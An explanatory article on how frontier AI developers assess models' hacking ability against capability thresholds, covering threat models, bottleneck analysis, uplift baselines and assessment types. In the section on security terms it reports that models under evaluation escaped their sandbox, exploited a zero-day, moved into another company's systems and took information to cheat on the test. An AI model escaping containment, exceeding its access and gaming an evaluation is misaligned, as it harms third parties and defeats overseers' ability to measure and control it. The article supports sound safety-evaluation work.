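# How cyber capability assessments inform frontier AI threshold decisions

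## What a cyber capability assessment is and what it decides

A cyber capability assessment is a procedure by which an AI developer gathers and weighs evidence about how well a model can hack. By the time the developer has a new model, usually more capable than its last one, it has already published a policy, called a frontier AI framework, on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do about them. ("Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable general-purpose models of the day.) In that policy, the developer sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that oblige it to test further, add safeguards or hold back if a model reaches them. The developer uses the assessment to decide whether the new model's hacking ability calls for stronger safeguards, restricted access or a delay. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that all three were needed for GPT-6 Astra,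 the first model that the company placed at its highest cyber level.

A wrong assessment does harm in either direction. Criminals get a very capable assistant if the developer underrates the model, and the people who defend hospitals and banks go without a useful tool if the developer overrates it.

Most of the vocabulary for this work comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It uses "evaluation" to mean one structured test of a model in a given domain, such as a set of automatically marked hacking puzzles. A capability assessment is the whole procedure, which usually involves running several evaluations and then analysing the results. Experts who know how real attacks work have to judge whether the results can be trusted and what they would mean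 for an attacker. The last step is the threshold determination, the developer's formal judgement that the model has reached the threshold, has not reached it, or may have reached it.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), test scores inform the decision about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but they do not settle it. Every model that falls under the policy goes through automated tests before release. For each test, OpenAI has set an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Staff compile the scores into a report, along with anything that affects how to read them. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, then reviews the report. It can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as hands-on testing by human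 experts. The group bases its finding on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests are. It then makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

A test score should not decide the matter alone, partly because it can mislead. A model may do well because the answers were in its training data, or badly because it refused to attempt the tasks or because the testers gave it poor tools. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model. Even a perfectly accurate score would not account for who is using the model. "An impressive skill is not automatically a dangerous capability," Carter Musheno writes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Musheno argues that a skill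 becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a barrier that now keeps a particular actor from causing a particular harm. In Musheno's example, a state agency already has most of what it needs to get past the barrier and a novice has very little, so the same model can be enough for the agency and leave the novice well short. Testing the model alone cannot show how much an actor could already do without it.

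A cyber capability assessment does not cover whether the safeguards are good enough or whether the model behaves as its makers intend. OpenAI puts the evidence on safeguards in a separate report. Intended behaviour is a separate question because even a perfectly obedient model can be dangerous if a criminal uses it.

### The security terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that someone can use to make it do what its owner would not allow. An exploit is a working method of using such a flaw to gain access or control. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be hard, and many tests measure whether a model can do it. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch (a correction to the software) exists yet. A hardened target is a system with up-to-date patches and strong defences. Attackers often need a zero-day to get into a hardened target because its known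 vulnerabilities have already been fixed, which is why the two terms often appear together in company thresholds.

An attack usually continues after the intruder breaks in. The intruder may start with an ordinary account that has few rights and need to gain more, up to full control of the machine. This step is called privilege escalation. The whole sequence of steps, from the first look at the target to the final damage, is called the attack chain, or "kill chain".

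An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, running a command, reading the output and choosing what to do next. The harness is the software that lets the model do this in a test, and a bad harness may make a good model look weak. A sandbox is an environment with strict limits on contact with the outside, where developers can let a model attempt an attack without harming anyone.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident that involved most of these terms. According to CSIS, models undergoing an internal cyber evaluation escaped their sandbox, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, escalated their privileges and moved from system to system. They eventually got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

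### From threat model to safeguards

An assessment begins with a threat model, which describes who might use an AI model to cause harm, by which steps and against which targets. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends identifying the worst plausible outcomes, laying out the attack chain that leads to each, and stating the assumptions about the attackers' skills and resources. Developers can then look in each chain for bottlenecks that now stop most attackers and that a capable model might remove, and choose evaluations relevant to those bottlenecks.

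Suppose a developer worries about small extortion gangs that lock hospital records and demand a ransom. It asks security experts what holds such gangs back. They answer that the gangs can already find targets and buy the software that locks the files. The main things the gangs lack are someone who can turn a newly announced vulnerability into a working exploit and someone who can then get from the first machine they break into to the records. The developer builds a test for each of these bottlenecks.

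In the exploit test, the model receives forty known vulnerabilities, all in laboratory copies of real software. It produces working exploits for twenty-four of them, or 60 percent. In the network test, it makes ten attempts on a simulated hospital network and never reaches the records.

Analysis changes how both results should be read. Twenty of the forty vulnerabilities had exploits on the public internet before the model's training data ended. The model solved eighteen of those, quite possibly from memory, but only six of the twenty newer ones, so the relevant success rate is closer to 30 percent. Using free tools without the model, people with skills similar to the gang's solve one of the newer twenty. The difference is the uplift, the improvement that comes from using this model when other tools are already available. Here it is considerable, because a gang needs only one hole that a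 hospital has been slow to patch. In four of the ten attempts at the network test, the model was still making progress when its hour ran out, so it may have failed more because of the time limit than because of a lack of ability.

The company's decision-makers cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold, so they treat it as though it has. They have the model refuse requests to build exploits, monitor accounts that keep trying, allow only verified hospital security teams to use the full capability, and order a longer network test.

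Suppose instead that the model had solved the same eighteen older problems but none of the newer ones, and had stalled at the first machine however long it ran. Its score on the exploit test would have dropped only from 60 to 45 percent, but the judgement would have reversed, because the developer would have had a fair case for a rule-out, an argument from evidence that the model has not reached the threshold.

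Real assessments are messier than this. Developers choose among three types of assessment, which differ in thoroughness, and a surprising result can send them back to the threat model. Some also separate the people who run the tests from those who make the final decision. The Frontier Model Forum explains that this lets technical experts consider safety without direct pressure from the project. Work on safeguards can also begin before the assessment is finished, and OpenAI has committed to starting it once a model looks likely to cross a threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused some internal work on Astra when it could say only that it was unable to rule out the highest level.

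### One skill, two uses

Finding a vulnerability takes the same skill whether the finder means to patch it or to break in. Security professionals call such abilities dual-use. AI has already been used for defence. CSIS reports that the AI systems in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

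This makes a cyber threshold hard to set, because a test of the skill measures both uses at once. A model that scores high on finding flaws makes software safer if software makers use it first and patch what it finds, but it raises the risk of attack if attackers use it first or nobody installs the patches. The outcome depends on how quickly each side adopts the model, which is decided outside the laboratory. The reference point also changes. The Frontier Model Forum points out that new vulnerabilities appear while others are patched, and that today's advanced capability may later become common defensive practice. A threshold that made sense when a company wrote it can therefore become too strict or too lax even if the model stays the same.

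Safeguards can also hinder legitimate users for the same reason. OpenAI warned that the extra checks on Astra could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. CSIS argues that policy should avoid restricting such models too much and should make sure that defenders can use them before attackers do. That argument is about who gets access first, and it doesn't give developers a reason to set cyber thresholds high or overlook what a model can do. If anything, developers need to know the model's capability quite precisely to decide what to reserve for vetted defenders. The Frontier Model Forum notes that applicants can fabricate credentials to pass vetting, and that small organisations may lack the staff and money to meet strict requirements.

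### Where the practice comes from

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. It was based on if-then commitments, under which the company would introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from countries including the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, as the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced. The full text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each signatory to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to assess whether a model has breached them. A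 few companies had already been doing this. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, the company commits not to develop or deploy the model at all. The signatories also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and capability assessments have to make that possible.

The commitments contain no method for doing so. The Frontier Model Forum described one for severe risks in general in April 2025. In February 2026 it published its report on cyber, the first in the series to cover a single domain. Both draw on the practice of the Forum's own members, so they are good evidence of what leading developers do and agree on, but weaker evidence that those practices are enough.

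The commitments were voluntary, but California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish such frameworks. OpenAI (2026) has issued a separate document to show how its practices align with the Californian and European rules.

Looking back after two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) wrote that thresholds fixed in advance had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models had clearly come close to some of them, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed them. Its example was biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests. The company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high.

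Not every framework still contains a cyber threshold. The Forum's February report, correct as of January 2026, lists one for Anthropic. By August, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), offensive cyber was not among the four threat models in the company's policy and had no formal rating, although it accounted for more of the changes in that month's risk report than any other subject.

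## Turning a threshold into questions that can be tested

A cyber threshold is usually a sentence or two of ordinary prose. Before anyone can test a model against it, the developer has to decide which attackers and targets to consider, how much help from the model would matter, and what to compare that help with. Companies decide these things differently, so a model can reach one company's threshold and stay below another's.

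### Six companies' thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum collected the cyber thresholds of six of its members in a table that was correct as of January 2026. In paraphrase, they are:

| Company | What a model at the threshold can do | Who carries out the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled person (roughly undergraduate knowledge of hacking) material help in finding valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation | A person with the model |
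| Anthropic (since replaced) | Significantly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding chains of zero-day exploits | Either |
| Google DeepMind | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | A person with the model |
| Meta | Cyber 1: break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish. Cyber 2: find critical zero-days in popular, current software and exploit them reliably before defenders can patch. Cyber 3: cause widespread economic damage through fraud and scams at scale | Mostly the model alone |
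| Microsoft | High: give people of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks. Critical: give low-skilled people such help with major vulnerabilities, or let well-funded experts carry out new strategies against hardened targets | A person with the model |
| OpenAI | High: remove bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. Critical: develop zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems unaided, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Mostly the model alone |

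The table's entries for Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft are current as of January. Anthropic's entry comes from version 2.2 of its policy and is no longer in the policy. Anthropic replaced that version on February 24, 2026, eleven days after the Forum published the table. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July.

OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025, and the company was still using it in September 2026, when it placed Astra at the Critical level. OpenAI is rewriting it. In August, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards throughout training as well as at release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, says a framework for the new training practices is still in progress.

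### Four kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum classes Meta's thresholds as outcome thresholds and the other five companies' as capability thresholds. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains both kinds and two others that developers and researchers have proposed.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. It is easy to check, but it is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. Better algorithms let developers build capable models with less computation, and a very large model may have only harmless skills.

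A risk threshold limits the probability and size of the harm itself. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do this because they have records of many flights and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable history, so their estimates of risk are much less reliable.

Capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do, are a compromise. Developers can test for an ability, but the damage it does may depend on where people use it. An outcome threshold is defined by a harmful event, such as the takeover of a corporate network. The developer sets out scenarios that lead to that event, then tests whether the model would uniquely enable one of them.

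The Forum suggests combining different kinds of threshold. A developer could use computation as a first filter, then compare the new model with a reference model to see whether its relevant abilities have materially changed.

These labels are imprecise. The Forum classifies Google DeepMind's threshold under capability, but the threshold names no particular ability. It refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", and expected harm is probability multiplied by magnitude, which is what a risk threshold measures. Google DeepMind therefore has to decide which abilities would produce that much harm before it can test for them. Meta's Cyber 1, which the Forum classifies under outcomes, is much closer to something a tester could set up in a laboratory.

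### The two shared concerns

Most of the frameworks cover two risks. A model could let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or it could carry out whole attacks by itself.

The first worry is that a model could help beginners carry out attacks by explaining error messages, suggesting what to try next or writing the parts they cannot. The second worry also involves scale and speed. An autonomous system can run continuously against many targets, while human attackers get tired and can work on only so many at once. The Forum is concerned that such attacks could overwhelm defenders.

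Showing that a model helps beginners takes different evidence from showing that it can attack alone. For the first, a developer ideally compares people who have the model with people who don't. For the second, the developer gives the model a target and lets it work without help. Success on the second test is some evidence that the model would help beginners, because a beginner with access to an autonomous attacker needs only to state a goal. The reverse inference is weak, because a model may teach beginners very well and still get off track after twenty steps on its own.

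Neither worry fully covers the most dangerous attackers. The Forum observes that frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled, well-funded groups, such as state hacking units, though these may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception. The Forum also leaves open whether a developer should count a small benefit to very many beginners the same as a large benefit to one capable group.

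### Words that leave room for judgement

Several frameworks require uplift to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but the Forum's table includes no number for any of these words. If a model raises beginners' success rate from 2 percent to 6 percent, a developer can accurately describe the change as a tripling or as an increase of four percentage points. The Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgement and that this makes companies' findings hard to compare.

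"Hardened" is just as open to interpretation. One team might test a server with every patch installed but no other protection. Another might add monitoring software, separate the network into zones and have staff respond to alarms. A model could defeat the first setup and fail against the second. Meta's entry gives full patching and multi-factor authentication (which requires more than a password to log in) as examples of best practice, but the Forum finds limited agreement across the industry on what best practice is.

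Even "severe" harm has no agreed definition. OpenAI defines it as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) puts the economic damage that frameworks generally prioritise at tens of billions of dollars. Economic damage of 50 billion dollars would be on the Forum's scale but below OpenAI's threshold.

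Some of this vagueness is probably unavoidable. If a company wrote "succeeds on 40 percent of test X" into its policy, the number would be useless once test X became too easy. But vagueness becomes a problem when a developer decides what "many" or "significant" means only after seeing the results. The developer can avoid this by keeping the policy general and writing down a specific interpretation before each round of testing.

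### How the baseline changes the answer

Uplift is a comparison, so its size depends on what the person would otherwise have used. The Forum describes two ways to choose what to compare the model with. A fixed baseline uses the tools available on a particular date, even after newer ones appear. A marginal assessment uses whatever is available now, sometimes including other companies' models.

Suppose beginners attempt 100 attack tasks. They complete 5 with the tools of 2021, 30 with the best model already on the market and 36 with a new model. The new model's uplift is 31 tasks over the 2021 tools but 6 over the best existing model. If the developer has decided that an uplift of 10 or more tasks is significant, the new model crosses the threshold only when compared with the 2021 tools.

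If four more models follow, each adding 6 tasks and becoming part of the baseline for the next, beginners will be able to complete 60 tasks. That is twice as many as before the first of the five releases, even though no single release counted as significant. The Forum calls this "risk creep".

A fixed baseline prevents that, but as years pass, a developer may end up restricting help that anyone can get from a less careful competitor, with little benefit to the public. A comparison with 2021 also doesn't account for changes in the world that are unrelated to AI.

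As of June 2025, companies used different baselines to assess their models. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments. Microsoft compared its models with currently available tools, including models that anyone can download. Meta looked for outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, could not already produce. Amazon compared its models with public research and existing tools. Google reserved the right to adjust security levels for a model if its abilities were not meaningfully different from those of other widely available models and nobody had shown that those other models had caused or contributed to severe harm.

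OpenAI uses both approaches at different points. It tracks a category of risk only if the harm is "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it in that way with existing tools, and it gives 2021 as an example comparison date. Its High threshold for biology mentions the 2021 tools. Its Critical threshold for cyber describes only what the model can do, so a strong rival model would not change whether Astra had reached it. However, if another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it finds no meaningful increase in overall risk, announces the change publicly and remains more protective than the other developer.

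### Threat modelling, step by step

Developers use threat modelling to turn threshold definitions into specific tests. Analysts can begin with a disaster, such as an attack that cuts off a regional electricity supplier, and work back to what would cause it. They can also begin with a model's abilities and ask how someone might misuse them. The Forum recommends doing both.

The analysts first establish that the outcome is plausible and severe. They look at past attacks, such as the destructive NotPetya program that spread around the world in 2017, and consult industry experts. Then they specify the attacker, in this case a small political group with ordinary computing skills and little money.

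Next, developers write out the steps of the attack, from first contact to blackout. They commonly borrow standard descriptions that security professionals already use. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an attack into seven stages. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares the malicious software (weaponization), gets it to the target (delivery), uses a flaw to run it (exploitation), sets up lasting access (installation), directs the software from outside (command and control) and does the damage (actions on objectives). MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques seen in real attacks, describes each stage in more detail.

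The analysts also state their assumptions. They might assume that the supplier patches its office computers promptly and that the group has no insider. These assumptions determine how difficult the later test is and are the first things to revisit if the result is surprising.

Once the steps and assumptions are laid out, experts can identify where this group would fail today. They may conclude that the group could find the supplier's staff online but could not break into a fully patched remote-access system or understand the industrial equipment behind it. Useful tests would measure whether the model can overcome each of these two bottlenecks, and whether it does so much better than the tools the group already has. A test of whether the model can write convincing emails would be of little use here, even if the model did well.

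Finally, the team keeps the threat model up to date, because attackers adopt new methods, defenders close old routes, and an incident may show that an obstacle was easier to get past than the experts believed.

### Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public example of this process. The Google DeepMind team sees the danger mainly as AI reducing the time, skill and money an attack requires. Some stages of an attack have always been slow or have needed rare skills, and a model that makes those stages faster or easier changes who can attack and how often.

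They began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, involving attackers from over 20 countries. Google's own threat analysts had catalogued the attempts. Combining these with other records of attacks, the team selected seven typical attack chains that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI:

- phishing, or tricking people with false messages
- malware, including ransomware
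- denial of service, which overwhelms a system with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which abuses a website's database
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages

The records are good evidence of what attackers were trying, but weaker evidence of what future attackers will try. This is because people attempt what they think current models can do, and Google could count only the attempts it noticed.

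To find the bottlenecks, the team studied detailed reconstructions of past breaches and then checked its conclusions with ten offensive security experts from Google. The experts considered thirteen major attacks since 2010, including NotPetya and Stuxnet. For each stage, they estimated the working days and money that a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. The researchers converted the days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year, and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10 percent of an attack's total cost.

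Weaponization, the preparation of the attack software, was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and took 36 percent of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took an average of 19 percent. A single case can heavily skew such averages. The final stage cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 when the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign is excluded.

These figures show that removing one bottleneck has a limited benefit for a skilled attacker. If a model eliminated the work of weaponization, the average attack would still take nearly two-thirds as much work as before. Reconnaissance would rise to about 30 percent of the remaining work, and the next assessment would have to concentrate on different stages. The calculation is much less informative for beginners, because the estimates are for someone who can do every stage given enough time. A beginner who cannot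 write an exploit at all gains more from a model than the saved working days suggest. The survey is therefore better evidence about the scale of attacks than about how much models help non-experts.

The team then chose 50 challenges that exercised the bottleneck skills. They came from the private collection of the testing company Pattern Labs, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50, including 4 of the 28 medium challenges and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded in 40 percent of attempts at avoiding detection and related skills, but in only about 6 percent of attempts at exploiting vulnerabilities. Many failures came from small errors in commands, or from the model repeating slight variations of a plan that was not working.

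*Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) concluded that models at the time were unlikely, on their own, to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. It also found that existing tests neglected evasion (hiding from defenders) and persistence (keeping access over time), where AI could be especially useful.

The first conclusion is now out of date. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's score on one capture-the-flag exercise, a set of security puzzles, rose from 27 percent with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. By September 2026, OpenAI had found that Astra met its Critical threshold. These findings come from different tests and a different company's models, so they don't show how Astra would do on the 50 challenges, but they make the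 2025 result useless as reassurance about current models. The method is still usable, and so are the cost estimates, since they describe attacks carried out without AI.

### Five abilities to look for

The Forum has condensed the industry's concerns into five abilities that may indicate a model has reached a threshold. For each one, the developer should ask whether the model performs significantly better than other available resources.

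Helping to plan an attack, such as by gathering information about a target, is mainly relevant to the concern about non-experts. Finding a zero-day exploit and developing complex malware are relevant to both concerns, because the Forum counts a model that assists a person as well as one that works alone. Privilege escalation, in which the Forum includes moving through a system after the break-in, is also relevant to both. An autonomous attack requires it, because a model that breaks in but can go no further has not completed the attack. The fifth ability, completing an attack on a hardened target without human help, is direct evidence of autonomy.

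The five abilities don't deserve equal weight. Search engines have long made it easier to gather public information, so a high score there may add little, while success at the fifth ability usually requires several of the others. The Forum advises treating the five together and admits that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough.

### Breaking down OpenAI's Critical definition

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that the model, equipped with tools but working without human intervention, can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into "functional" zero-day exploits "of all severity levels". The second is that it can devise and carry out complete, novel attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

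A model reaches the threshold if it meets every condition in either half. To rule the threshold out, a developer must show that the model fails at least one condition in each half. A model that develops exploits for dozens of hardened systems but fails to navigate any simulated network is still at the Critical level.

OpenAI does not publish a breakdown of this kind in its framework. One reasonable version is:

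| Condition | Result that would count for it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **First half** | | |
| The flaw is a zero-day | The software's maker confirms that it did not know of the flaw | A description or fix was already public |
| The exploit works | It gains access repeatedly on fresh copies of the system | The model only reports the flaw or crashes the program |
| All severity levels | Successes range from minor flaws to ones that give full control | Every success involves a minor flaw |
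| Many hardened, critical systems | The model succeeds on varied, fully updated systems that essential services use | It succeeds on one product, or only with defences switched off |
| No human intervention | Logs show an opening instruction and no later help | A person points out the faulty code or repairs the exploit |
| **Second half** | | |
| Only a high-level goal | The model chooses the route itself | The instructions set out the steps |
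| A novel strategy | Experts find no precedent for the central method | The model repeats a published attack |
| Complete attack on a hardened target | It gets from outside to the goal past current defences | It stops partway in every attempt |

A failure in the right-hand column counts only if the testers gave the model suitable tools, enough time and enough attempts.

Some conditions remain difficult to test even in this form. A model that succeeds on 25 of 30 systems has clearly succeeded on "many". If it succeeds on 4, the developer needs to have chosen a minimum number in advance and to know whether the four systems have anything in common. Success on four unrelated systems suggests a general ability, but if all four share one faulty component, the model may have found only one flaw.

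The sensible reading of "all severity levels" is that the model's ability extends to the most severe flaws. Taken literally, the phrase would exclude a model that found only those flaws, although such a model would be more dangerous than one that found a mixture. OpenAI's description of the associated risk offers some guidance on "novel", since its examples are new zero-days and new methods of command and control. Those examples suggest that an attack could follow a familiar sequence and still qualify if one important part of it was new.

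When OpenAI announced its finding on Astra, it restated the threshold in plainer language, describing a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This is easier to satisfy than the framework's "without human intervention", since a long attempt in which a person stepped in twice would meet the looser condition but not the stricter one. The restatement also leaves out the severity levels and the second half of the definition. A public summary need not repeat every clause, and OpenAI may well have applied the stricter wording in its assessment. But a tester who worked from the summary could count an attempt as a success when the framework would exclude it.

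## Choosing how thorough an assessment to run

Once a developer has broken a threshold into testable conditions, few new models justify testing against all of them, because many are smaller, cheaper or slightly improved versions of models the developer has already studied. The Frontier Model Forum describes three types of assessment. A relative capability assessment compares the new model with one that the developer has already assessed. A bottleneck assessment tests for specific skills that attackers currently lack. A threat simulation assessment has the model, or people using it, attempt a large part of an attack under realistic conditions. Developers often start with the type that takes the least work and stop once they can conclude that the model is below the threshold. They may also run two types at once, or return to one after a surprising result.

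### Relative capability assessments

A relative assessment establishes whether the new model is more capable than one whose risk the developer already understands. Testers run the same tests on both models, which takes days because the tests are mostly automated. Many of the tests aren't about hacking, because ability in mathematics, science and programming tends to go along with ability in specialised fields. A model that is worse at all three is probably worse at writing exploits too.

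The comparison can clear a model in two ways. The new model may be weaker than one the developer judged safe without special safeguards. Or it may be about as capable as a model that is safe because of its safeguards, in which case the developer has to give it the same ones. OpenAI used the second argument in August 2026, when it updated Sol and Luna, the largest and smallest models in its GPT-5.6 family. Its safety report on the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), places the new versions below the Critical level because their measured abilities were similar to those of the July versions. OpenAI kept the July safeguards.

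If the developer underrated the old model, it will underrate the new one for the same reason. General scores can also hide a gain in one narrow field, and a new kind of ability may not affect them. A model that has learned to operate a computer through its screen could score lower than its predecessor on every written test and still be more useful to an intruder. The Forum therefore advises developers to ask experts, regardless of the scores, whether a new ability removes a bottleneck. Some new features need no extra testing because they give attackers nothing they could not already get.

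### Bottleneck assessments

A bottleneck assessment can clear a model that is very good at most parts of an attack, because the attacker is still stuck if every route to the harm requires a skill the model can't supply. The assessment usually takes a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive the model. They run automated tests, then manual ones, and experts review the results. Sometimes the testers also have to find better ways to draw out the model's best performance and start again.

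OpenAI's tests for its High level follow this logic. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanies the model, describes a review of past cyber incidents that did severe harm. Each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to expand the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI matched each skill with a test and set a passing mark. Earlier models missed at least one mark, and the company kept them below High. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, was not consistent enough. OpenAI calls passing all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" to show that a model is High, partly because the simulated networks have no defenders who could interrupt the attack.

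The argument depends on those skills being necessary. Past attackers were people, who waste a great deal of time if they fail nine times out of ten, but someone with a cheap model might accept that failure rate and try ten thousand poorly monitored targets. The Forum warns that experts can identify the wrong bottleneck, and that an attacker can combine two models with complementary strengths when testers have only examined each one alone. A clearance can also go out of date, because a model that fails with today's tools may succeed with better ones, so some developers set a date for reassessment.

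### Threat simulation assessments

Threat simulations come closest to measuring what an attacker could do with the model. Testers either have the model build a complete attack alone in a realistic environment, or compare beginners who have the model with beginners who don't.

Evaluators can use a simulation to clear a model without assuming which skills are bottlenecks. The model may do well on narrow tasks but be ineffective in the realistic setting, or it may raise the attackers' success rate too little to add much risk. The Forum considers simulations the most direct measure of risk widely available, but also extremely expensive. It suggests running them periodically instead of for every release, and applying the results to similar models.

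A model that fails an attack in a simulation may still be capable of it. If its true success rate is one in ten, ten independent attempts will all fail about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10). The model might also succeed in a slightly different scenario. Simulations can also overstate what a model could do in a real attack, because testers provide a clear goal, working tools and a target within reach, all of which a real attacker has to find. In practice, simulations and bottleneck assessments overlap, and a long test on a simulated network can serve as either.

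### What the choice depends on

The cheapest assessment needs mainly engineers and computing time. The others need people who can judge whether an exploit would work outside the laboratory, and a small company may have to hire them. Large companies also look for ways to save effort. In August, OpenAI skipped one of its three biology tests for the Critical level because the other two results were already below their thresholds, and under the company's majority rule the third could not change the outcome. Skipping the test left OpenAI without a figure to compare with later models.

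Developers also consider how capable they expect the model to be. When OpenAI placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in November 2025, it wrote that it expected capability to keep increasing rapidly. Less than three months later, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. Developers who expect such an increase have reason to prepare harder tests before the next model exists, because a realistic network is difficult to build in the two weeks before a launch.

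The further a model is from the threshold, the more measurement error a developer can tolerate. If experts associate a score of about 70 on some test with dangerous ability, and scores can be wrong by 8 points, then a model that scores 26 when the last one scored 20 is still far away, even with the full error. A rise from 64 to 66 is smaller but much more worrying, because the true value may already be over 70. For this reason, the Forum reports, many developers decide in advance how large a gain in performance, or how long a period of time, will trigger a fuller assessment, however far from the threshold the model seems to be. They also tend to test too many models rather than too few, since missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

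A developer can use only the tests that exist, and some soon become too easy. OpenAI chose its current set of 63 capture-the-flag challenges from ones that GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, rarely solved. By July, Sol was scoring 96.7 percent on them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). When the best model gets a nearly perfect score, the test can still identify weaker models, but it can't measure how much stronger the next one is. Threat simulations can measure stronger models, but developers have less experience with them and still disagree about how to estimate risk from the results.

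Planned deployment matters because a model's affordances, such as tools and internet access, affect what an attacker can do with it. A chatbot that only writes text needs a person to carry out every command. A coding agent can carry them out itself, so the developer has to consider autonomous attacks as well as the help a model could give inexperienced attackers. Default settings are a poor guide to how a model will be used. GPT-5.3-Codex has no network access by default when it runs on OpenAI's computers, but users can allow it to reach chosen sites or the whole internet, so an assessment of the offline version alone would miss how some customers use it.

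Vetting users can justify a lighter assessment at first. If only a few trusted security firms have access to the model, an unskilled criminal is unlikely to get it, and the developer can continue testing during this limited release. But the developer has to vet users before giving them access. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI gave the advanced cyber capabilities to every logged-in user and required proof of identity only from those who often used the riskier functions. Under such a policy, the developer has to assume that criminals can use the model at least briefly.

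Publishing a model's weights calls for the most caution. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model privately and train it further. Once they are public, the developer can't monitor use, enforce refusals or withdraw the model after a mistake, so it can't clear the model by comparing it with one that is safe only because of such controls. It has to show that the bottlenecks would remain even if outsiders removed the safeguards and trained the model for hacking.

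### Early screening

Companies with many research teams need a way to decide which training runs deserve attention, and some use a compute threshold. A common estimate of compute, in arithmetic operations, is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Models below the threshold skip the full assessment unless they have a potentially dangerous specialty. The developer can apply this filter before training begins, but OpenAI's smaller models show that small size alone gives little reassurance. Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the GPT-5.6 family, outscored GPT-5.4 on the capture-the-flag set, and in July OpenAI rated smaller members of a family as High for the first time.

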